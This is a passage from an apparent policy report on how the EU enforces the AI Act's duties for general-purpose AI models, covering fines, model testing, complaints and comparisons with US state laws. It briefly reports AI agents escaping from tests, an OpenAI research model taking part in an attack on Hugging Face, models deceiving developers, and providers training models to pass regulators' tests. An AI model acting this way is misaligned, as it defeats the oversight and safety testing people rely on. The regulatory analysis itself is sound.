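An engineer at A could report the same problem anonymously through the Whistleblower Tool. The AI Office can then ask further questions through the tool's secure inbox without learning who the engineer is, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Such a report could be especially useful if A's internal test results differ from the ones it sent to the AI Office.

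The scientific panel can raise an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or should count as carrying systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. Issuing an alert requires a simple majority of all members, or at least 31 votes if the panel has 60 members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its overview of enforcement.

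Members of the public have no direct way to complain about breaches by model providers. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it accepts only complaints about AI systems and expressly excludes Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who finds that a provider has published no training summary can't use it. She can't use the complaint channel for downstream providers either, because she hasn't built anything on the model. This gap is strange because lawmakers created the copyright policy and training summary largely for people like her.

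The Future of Life Institute suggests complaining to a national authority under Article 85, which anyone can do. That authority could then ask the Commission to investigate, but the institute acknowledges that it isn't yet clear whether such complaints can concern models. An individual can also write to the AI Office, which may investigate on its own initiative, but Chapter V gives individuals no right to a formal procedure.

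### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office would probably talk to A first. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It held these talks with providers during the year before enforcement began and planned to intensify them afterwards. It would use its formal powers where talks aren't enough. The Act also allows, but doesn't require, a "structured dialogue" before a request for information, access or measures.

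Talks between the AI Office and a model provider can settle a technical misunderstanding in days, and the provider's engineers may explain things that its documents leave out. But outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked for or what it accepted.

If talks with a model's provider don't resolve a complaint, the Commission can send the provider a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It may ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

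In this case, the Commission might ask for every attempt that A's testers made to get past the filter. A had reported that the model could break into 6% of simulated networks with the filter on, compared with 38% without it. If A sends just the 6% figure again, the Commission could fine it for giving an incomplete answer, even if the filter turns out to work well.

### Testing the model

The AI Office can also test the model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks from a model already classed as carrying them. Both conditions would apply to A.

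The second reason doesn't cover a small, efficient model that nobody has yet classified as carrying systemic risk. If its provider answered every question fully, the AI Office would have to classify the model that way before it could test it for systemic risk.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for:

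- access through an API
- the source code and the model's parameters
- access to the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during use
- all the levels of access that the provider's employees have

With API access alone, the AI Office could test only the filtered model. With the same access as A's employees, testers could also run the model without the filter, check the 38% figure and study how the filter fails. The Commission can require A to switch off any logging of the tests, so that A can't train the model to pass them.

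The Commission may appoint independent experts to test models. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider their financial and personal links to AI companies, including contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked with the companies that make them. If the Commission applied the independence criterion strictly, it might have to choose people with less experience. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, however, so the Commission has some room for judgement.

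### Measures up to withdrawal from the market

Suppose the experts find ways around A's filter, and the model breaks into 30% of the networks instead of 6%. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may ask a provider to do:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

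The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission could ask A to improve the filter, or to offer the unfiltered model only to security companies whose identity A has checked.

The wording of Article 93 leaves a gap for Article 55. The Commission can directly ask a provider to publish a missing training summary, because Article 53 requires one, but it needs an evaluation before it can ask for better safeguards against a systemic risk. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission asks a provider to withdraw a model, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

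Withdrawing a model from the market works best when the provider controls access to it. The provider can close its API within hours to European customers, who would then need another model. Withdrawal does little about a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may make them binding and end its action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer changes to end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. The public benefits if the changes come sooner than they would through years of litigation. But if the Commission accepts vague commitments, the provider avoids a penalty and changes very little.

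If a provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen proceedings. But Article 101 doesn't list a broken commitment as a separate reason for a fine. The Commission might therefore have to prove the original breach, or request a measure and wait for the provider to refuse.

In an emergency, the European Commission's regulation allows it to take interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must have initial evidence of a breach, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power could be important when a provider's risk report reaches the AI Office only on launch day.

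The legal basis for these interim measures is open to challenge. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions them, and lawmakers authorised the Commission to write only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation merely sets out how to do so quickly.

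### The provider's right to be heard

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The provider may submit up to 50 pages, with supporting evidence in annexes, and can ask for more time.

A provider accused of a breach can see the evidence against it. The Commission must give it every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, but may not share it with the provider. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel.

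These rules concern fines. For other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model from the market, providers have the general procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes these rights as a safeguard.

The Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach. If the breach is continuing, the five years start when it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a provider's breach ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent a request in October 2028, the deadline would move from October 2031 to October 2033. Further steps could extend it to October 2036 at the latest, not counting any time a case is before the Court of Justice.

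### How high a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
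| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |

The percentage sets the maximum fine only for companies with more than €500 million in annual turnover. Below that, the maximum is the fixed sum, which can be severe for a small developer. A company with a turnover of €200 million could in theory be fined 7.5% of it, and one with €10 million could be fined more than its entire annual turnover. But fines must be proportionate, so the Commission would have to set them far below the maximum for most small companies.

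The same maximum applies if a provider breaks a duty, fails to answer a request for information, refuses to take a requested measure or denies access to its model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 does not include one. A company that relied on his figures would underestimate the maximum fine for withholding documents by two thirds, or by half if the company is small.

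The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, as well as any commitments under the Code. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Losing access to the EU market may cost a large provider more than a fine. Suppose a provider has a turnover of €100 billion, including €20 billion a year from products that use the model in the EU. Two months off the market would cost it about €3.3 billion in sales, slightly more than the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop could do more damage than a single penalty.

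### The AI Office's separate powers over AI systems

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, under different rules from those for models. The European Union's Digital Omnibus extended this role in July 2026. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over most systems built on a model that the same provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

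If A bought B, supervision of the recruitment tool would therefore move from a national authority to the AI Office, even if the tool's code did not change. National authorities still supervise some systems built on a group's own model, including those in medical devices and other regulated products, and those for critical infrastructure or the courts.

Lawmakers wanted the same officials to examine a model and the product built on it, because separate authorities might each see only part of a problem. If A's chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, the cause may be in the model, the filter or the way the two interact.

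| | Models under Chapter V | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | The provider must answer | The AI Office can choose a voluntary request or a binding decision |
| Inspections of offices | No power in the Act | Allowed at premises in the EU |
| Maximum fine for false information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily penalties to force compliance | Article 101 mentions them but sets no amount | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
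| Publication of decisions | No express duty | The AI Office must publish decisions on breaches and commitments |

In several respects, the AI Office has stronger powers over A's chatbot than over the underlying model. Officials investigating the chatbot can enter A's offices in Dublin, copy records and question staff. When they investigate the model, they have to ask for documents and can't search for an email in which an engineer warned that the filter didn't work, so they depend more on whistleblowers.

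The AI Office may use information it obtains by inspecting a system for any purpose under the Act. If it found an email while investigating the chatbot, it could arguably use that email in a case about the model. But if it inspected the chatbot only to gather evidence about the model, A would have good grounds to complain that the Office was evading the limits of its powers.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

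The AI Office opened its complaint and whistleblower channels when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Mätzler dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August. On 1 September, the Commission announced that it had contacted more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

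| Recipients | Topics |
|---|---|
| Companies that develop some of the most advanced models | Safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release |
| Companies that hadn't published a detailed training summary or joined informal talks | Copyright and training data |

Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but the Commission's figure covers all the requests. In this group, the formal letters went to companies that had stayed away from informal talks, which fits the AI Office's preference for dialogue.

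The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. This could mislead a company that knows the rules for AI systems, under which it may decline to answer a "simple request". Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a company that ignored the letter because of its title would risk a fine.

The Commission's language became firmer after AI agents escaped from tests. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

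In November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, as ECO reported. By early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any model provider.

Four months without a fine doesn't mean enforcement is weak. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, whose duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but companies saw that the Commission was prepared to investigate them. Soares reported that researchers had urged the Commission to use its AI powers early for the same reason.

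### Whether the AI Office has enough staff and expertise

Before enforcement began, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The AI Office can also consult the scientific panel and its Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

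This is probably enough for the simpler duties. An official can check in a few hours whether a training summary exists and whether the provider has completed every part of the template.

Testing a model takes far more work. If the AI Office followed the Code's norm of 20 business days and assigned five people to each of the four named risks, testing one model would occupy 20 people, about half the safety unit, for a month. The unit also has to read the companies' risk reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases. It could test a few models thoroughly each year, but not every new model from ten or more developers.

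Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the size of the safety unit. In July, the European Union added a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office to the Act, but made it subject to the normal budget procedure, so the promise doesn't guarantee new posts. The same amendment gave the AI Office more systems to supervise.

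The AI Office already has a very broad legal right to examine models. The more serious limit is a shortage of people who can use that access, so the AI Office will have to rely on providers' own tests for most models. Outside experts can relieve the shortage, but the AI Office still needs enough skilled employees to decide what those experts should test and to judge their results.

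## Why these duties are seen as core safeguards

Supporters of Chapter V see its duties as core safeguards because little else in EU law covers the same dangers. They give several reasons, some of which support only part of the chapter. A core safeguard should also change what companies do, and so far there is limited evidence that these duties have done so.

### One flaw in many products

Companies that build on the same model share its faults. The researchers who campaigned for rules on general-purpose AI in April 2023 made this argument, as do Hacker and colleagues. Suppose 300 companies build recruitment tools on company A's model, and the model marks down CVs that contain a career break. Company A could correct the model once, whereas the 300 companies would each have to find the fault and work around it, and some would never look.

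Companies that use a model can sometimes fix such a fault themselves. Company B could remove dates from CVs before the model reads them, and a company that has downloaded a model's parameters can retrain it. But if B uses the model through an API, it can't change how A trained it.

Chapter V also does less about shared faults than one might expect from this argument. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it checked its training data for bias, but it doesn't have to correct a biased model. Only Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks, and it is limited to systemic risks from the most capable models. So the argument supports Article 55 better than Article 53.

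Hacker and colleagues also describe a danger that no provider can assess alone. Models from different companies can fail in the same way if their developers used similar data or designs. The AI Office is better placed to notice this because it can request documentation from every provider.

### Information that downstream companies need

According to recital 101 of the Act, companies that build a general-purpose AI model into their products need information from the model's provider to integrate it and to meet their own duties. A duty to provide this information would add little if providers shared enough of it voluntarily.

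Research on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, suggests that many developers don't fully document their models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) summarises earlier studies, one of which found that fewer than half of the models had a "card", the page on which a developer describes a model. Developers who wrote a card rarely filled in the section on limitations. Another study found that only 37.8% of models declared a licence in machine-readable form.

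Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4 million cards for models, datasets and applications, along with a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes. Only about 1,500 of these items mentioned the AI Act. The cards mostly contained claims of compliance or statements about who was responsible, in some cases the downstream user, and much less information about how anyone complied. This is a problem for a company like B, which learns that it is responsible but doesn't get the information it needs to act.

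These figures don't measure compliance. A developer can comply without mentioning the Act, most models on the platform probably aren't general-purpose, and many open-source developers are exempt from the duty to inform downstream companies. The researchers collected their data within weeks of the start of enforcement and counted only records in English.

The argument is strongest for a small company that buys access to a closed model. A large bank could make test results a condition of its contract, but a small company probably couldn't. Even so, the Act's minimum list of information that providers must give downstream companies leaves out test results, so the small company still has to ask for them.

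### Dangers that don't depend on the intended use

A recruitment tool is risky because of what employers use it for. Mondaq contrasts such tools with the most capable models, which can be dangerous before anyone knows how they will be used. It compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which could go into many civilian or military machines. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because an attacker may be able to use a model directly, without first building it into something else as an engine must be.

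A rule based on intended purpose would have treated Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a coding assistant, which isn't a high-risk use under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic described Mythos as a general-purpose model, and its hacking ability seems to have come from its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complex programs can also find and exploit their flaws.

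Soares calls the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's research model took part, a real-world example of the kind of systemic risk the Act was designed to address. But the attack also exposed a gap in the Act. The model had no intended commercial use, and the Act's research exemption may cover models that a company never plans to release.

The evidence is less direct for other dangers. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that today's risks were mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons were a more serious risk for the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The best way to find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous tasks is a human uplift study, but the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine developers it assessed had run one for its flagship model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management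 non-profit, told Soares that regulators shouldn't ignore biological risks or loss of control just because they had seen no "warning shot".

That is reasonable, since proof might come only from an attack. But it makes the case for Chapter V partly precautionary, and a duty to test models is easier to justify as a precaution than a ban on releasing them would be.

### What regulators can see

A regulator can't respond to a danger it doesn't know about. Tech Policy Press points out that competition has made companies more secretive, especially about training data. The average transparency score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the drop doesn't precisely measure how much companies' behaviour changed. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information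 they used to publish.

The Hugging Face attack gave politicians a reason to ask how much the Commission sees. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. A Commission official denied this. If the official is right, the reporting duty worked in its first major test, but outsiders can't check the official's account.

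In two later cases, independent researchers made incidents public before OpenAI did, so reporting duties alone didn't give the AI Office complete information. But once it knew about the incidents, it could require OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about them, and a false answer could lead to a fine. Without Chapter V, the companies could have declined to reply, so the power to demand information is one of the chapter's most valuable parts, even though much of the evidence will come from the companies themselves.

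### Protection while the high-risk rules are postponed

The last argument is that Chapter V provides more of the Act's protection for now than lawmakers originally planned, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

However, it can't replace the postponed rules. If a woman applies for a job through B's tool in 2026, Chapter V doesn't guarantee that the tool is accurate or that a human supervises it. She may benefit if A has reduced bias in its model, but she has to rely on data protection and equality law if the tool treats her unfairly.

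The transparency rules of Article 50 are also in force, but they address a different problem. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Chapter V is better suited to this danger because the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, although the Code's definition excludes many individual cases.

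This is the weakest of the five arguments. It will become much less persuasive when the high-risk rules apply, and until then it mainly shows how much protection is missing.

### Whether models are the wrong target

France, Germany and Italy argued in 2023 that the risk lies in the use of AI and not in the technology. Hacker and colleagues report that researchers have similarly criticized the final Act for assessing systemic risk at the level of the model when many harms arise only in a finished product.

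Sexual images made with xAI's Grok support this objection. The model could produce the images, but they became a large-scale problem because the social network X offered the tool to its users and let them share the results. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security. It couldn't yet enforce Chapter V then, but a law on platforms was also a natural choice for harm that spread through a platform.

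The AI Act contains rules for both models and products, though, and the two can work together. A rule on use suits recruitment, where the employer and the job are known, but not a model that attacks another company during a test, before any customer has used it. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum said that the companies that supply the technology and those that apply it should share responsibility, and that governments should make sure someone supervises them. The objection is therefore a good reason to have other rules alongside Chapter V, rather than to abolish it.

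### Whether companies would have acted anyway

Leading developers had safety policies before the EU's duties applied. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares companies' documents with the safety measures in the Code's third draft and finds relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. If companies already follow most of the rules, the duties may add paperwork without improving safety.

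But the five or more companies counted for each measure aren't necessarily the same ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies had adopted good practices unevenly. Of the twelve developers SaferAI's researchers scored, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%. Chapter V could therefore improve safety just by getting each company to do what a competitor already does.

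Companies have also kept voluntary commitments inconsistently, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They did best on measures such as watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated content, and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Article 55 makes adequate protection against theft a legal duty.

Companies can also weaken their voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Some now consider whether competitors would also pause. If two competitors will each pause only when the other does, neither will pause first. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had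 put a lasting alternative in place.

Virkkunen said the EU needs to supervise developers because companies under competitive pressure might release products they haven't tested enough (cash.ch). Signatories of the Code define acceptable risk themselves, so the AI Office would have to watch for definitions that let them lower the standard in response to competitors' behaviour.

### Company policies before and after August 2025

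If the duties changed behaviour, companies' policies should have improved after 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) gives the versions that five developers were using that autumn:

| Developer | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 |
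| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

Two of these versions appeared within eight weeks of the duties taking effect, but three appeared before then. Siméon Campos of SaferAI expected gradual change. In *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he predicted a significant effect by mid-2026.

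By then, all five companies had published fuller policies as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind had expanded its policy to cover manipulation, one of the four risks named in the Code, and the use of models inside the company. Other changes made the policies less strict, including the weaker promises to pause. The institute's reviewers also found that independent checks remained rare and that few of the companies' risk limits were measurable.

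The institute's overall grades don't show a general improvement either:

| Developer | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Published a safety framework | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F |
| Meta | No | Yes | D | D+ |
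| Z.ai | No | No | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F |

Of the eight companies with two grades, four had a lower second grade, and only Meta, which refused to sign the Code, had a higher one. The institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which may explain some of the lower grades. The grades also cover much more than the EU's duties.

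### Signatories and other companies

The companies that signed the Code include both the best and the worst performers in the table. The three leaders all signed, but so did xAI and Mistral. Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, although it may have given one to the AI Office, since the Code doesn't always require publication. Anthropic and Cohere, which had the highest and lowest scores in SaferAI's assessment, had both signed too.

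Signatories did slightly better than other companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Differences between types of business were much larger. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for the information.

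These comparisons can't establish what the Code achieved, for several reasons:

- Companies chose whether to sign, and those with good policies had less to change.
- Companies that didn't sign still have to comply with the Act. Meta's improvement could therefore be an effect of Article 55.
- California and New York passed laws on AI safety in late 2025, so many of the same companies had another reason to update their policies.
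- The Future of Life Institute counts signing the Code as a point in a company's favour, which makes its grades partly circular.
- Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose fines.
- Public documents don't show what companies do in private or what they send to the AI Office.

The training summaries are better evidence, because the Act requires a specific public document that companies had little other reason to write. Blankvoort and colleagues found none from any major developer by January 2026. By the time enforcement began, five developers, including xAI, had published at least one. xAI hadn't signed the Code's copyright or transparency chapters, so those commitments can't explain its summary.

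The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered more than the duty itself. But such pressure has limits, since none of the summaries the AI Accountability Lab reviewed listed the websites crawled.

### Whether documents make models safer

According to Hacker and colleagues, some critics call the rules on systemic risk "risk theatre". They fear that the rules give an appearance of control without making clear which risks companies must address. For example, a provider could write hundreds of pages about a model and then release it without changing it.

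The wording of companies' policies partly supports this criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. If a developer promises only to consider a pause, the AI Office can't easily show that it broke its promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could have checked whether colleagues followed the policy.

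Besides documentation, Article 55 requires providers to test their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. The Commission can also test a model itself. It is in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the test environments it is building, according to etailment.

Disclosure can also expose weaknesses that a regulator can address. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A regulator that learned this could ask what protected people during that period.

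For models without systemic risk, the critics have a stronger case. Article 53 requires their providers to keep records and share information, but not to make the model safe. These duties help others find problems, but they protect the public only if someone acts on the information.

### Harm to individuals and the lack of remedies

A safety regime aimed at mass attacks may do little for a person harmed by an ordinary AI product. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, criticise the Act's complaints procedure because an authority doesn't have to investigate or even reply, and no court reviews what it does. People have even less recourse when a model provider breaches the Act, because the Commission's public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about those breaches.

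Lawmakers assumed that other laws would give people remedies, including an AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew its proposal for that directive in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive can help some victims, but a court can order a company to hand over evidence only once proceedings have begun. Each member state decides whether victims can claim compensation for harm that isn't physical or financial.

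Under equality law, the woman whom B's tool rejected because of a bias in A's model must first present enough evidence to suggest discrimination. The burden of proof then moves to the other side. Gathering that evidence is hard because she can't see how the tool ranked her. A may have recorded its checks for bias, but it gives this information to the AI Office, not to her.

Chapter V could still help her indirectly. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier expect the Act's documentation duties to be useful in discrimination cases, although they focus on high-risk systems. If A has to keep records, a court may later be able to order A to disclose them. Organisations can also bring collective actions under the Act, but these are expensive and nobody yet knows how well they will work.

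Chapter V aims to prevent harm, and supporters can reply that other laws should compensate victims. But the critics are right that this doesn't help people when those laws fail them.

### What US state laws would leave in place

Without the EU rules, the largest American developers would still have to comply with US state safety laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

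| | Chapter V and the Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the strictest rules | 10^25 FLOP, with designation possible below it | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Minimum annual revenue for these rules | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; summary published if necessary | Published | Published in detail |
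| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws would cover fewer models. A's 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, above the EU threshold but below the state laws' threshold. According to Kaplan, the same is probably true of many Claude models released in 2026. Fines under the state laws would also be much lower. A company with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of up to €3 billion in the EU, about a thousand times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

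New York's law focuses on catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. That roughly matches three of the Code's four named risks but leaves out harmful manipulation. The law also doesn't cover discrimination.

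The definition of an incident is also narrow. New York's law requires a report if, for example, a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, or if a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face attack began during a test and caused no reported injuries, so it might not have qualified.

In other respects, the state laws are stricter. They give the public access to safety frameworks that the EU lets companies keep largely confidential. Both expressly cover models that companies use internally, whereas the EU's position on these is unclear. California can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. In the EU, breaking a commitment under the Code isn't enough for a fine. A drawback of California's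 approach is that companies have a reason to make their promises vague if they can be fined for breaking them.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's Code requires outside evaluators to test certain models, but it doesn't require a yearly audit of the whole company.

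Other businesses and rights holders would lose the most protection, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risk and don't replace the EU's rules on information for downstream companies, copyright policies or training summaries. B would have to negotiate for information about A's model, and a European novelist would lose the public summary of its training content.

European authorities would also lose the power to question a provider, test its model or take it off the EU market. New York lawmakers first voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they dropped the ban in negotiations with the governor. The US government can still use export controls, as it did in June 2026 to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, according to the Future of Life Institute. But it did so for US national security reasons, and Europeans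 have no say in such decisions.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light national regulation, and in January 2026 the department announced a task force to do this. If the department succeeded in court, the EU could no longer rely on these laws to replace even part of Chapter V.

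## What weakening the duties would do

Chapter V could lose much of its force without anyone repealing it. Lawmakers could postpone the duties, the Commission could apply them to fewer models, a revised Code could require less of its signatories, or the AI Office could enforce the rules leniently. Some of these steps need new legislation, but the Commission could take others on its own.

| Way to weaken the duties | Who decides | What has happened so far |
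|---|---|---|
| Postpone them | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Companies asked for two years in July 2025, and the Commission refused |
| Cover fewer models | The Commission, subject to a veto if it changes the 10^25 threshold | The Commission raised the lower threshold in its guidelines before publishing them |
| Ask less in the Code | The Code's drafters, then the Commission | Later drafts softened or dropped some commitments |
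| Enforce gently | The AI Office | Talks and information requests, but no fines by early December 2026 |

### The campaign for a two-year pause

In early July 2025, a month before the duties began to apply, more than 50 European business leaders signed an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz. They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules, then due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models. The EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter.

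They argued that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules were holding back European AI companies and the industries that wanted to use AI, and noted that the Code of Practice still hadn't appeared. Alphabet, Meta and other American companies also urged a delay, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*. Some governments did too, including Poland, which had suggested a "stop the clock" law like the one the EU had already used to postpone sustainability rules for companies, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

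Most of the European signatories ran companies that use AI or build products on it. Under Chapter V, such companies mainly receive information, so a pause would also have kept information from them. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release their own models, had more to gain from a pause. Both have since signed the Code.

The complaint about late guidance was fair. The final Code came out 23 days before the duties applied, and the Commission's guidelines came out 15 days before. But the Code was only about ten weeks late, which might have justified postponing the duties by a few months. The signatories wanted two years because they also hoped to use the time for "further simplification" of the rules.

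The Commission refused on 4 July. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause and no grace period, because the deadlines were part of a law that Parliament and Council had adopted. He said the Commission could discuss when signatories would start to apply the Code, since it was voluntary. The Commission later gave signatories until August 2026 to implement it in full.

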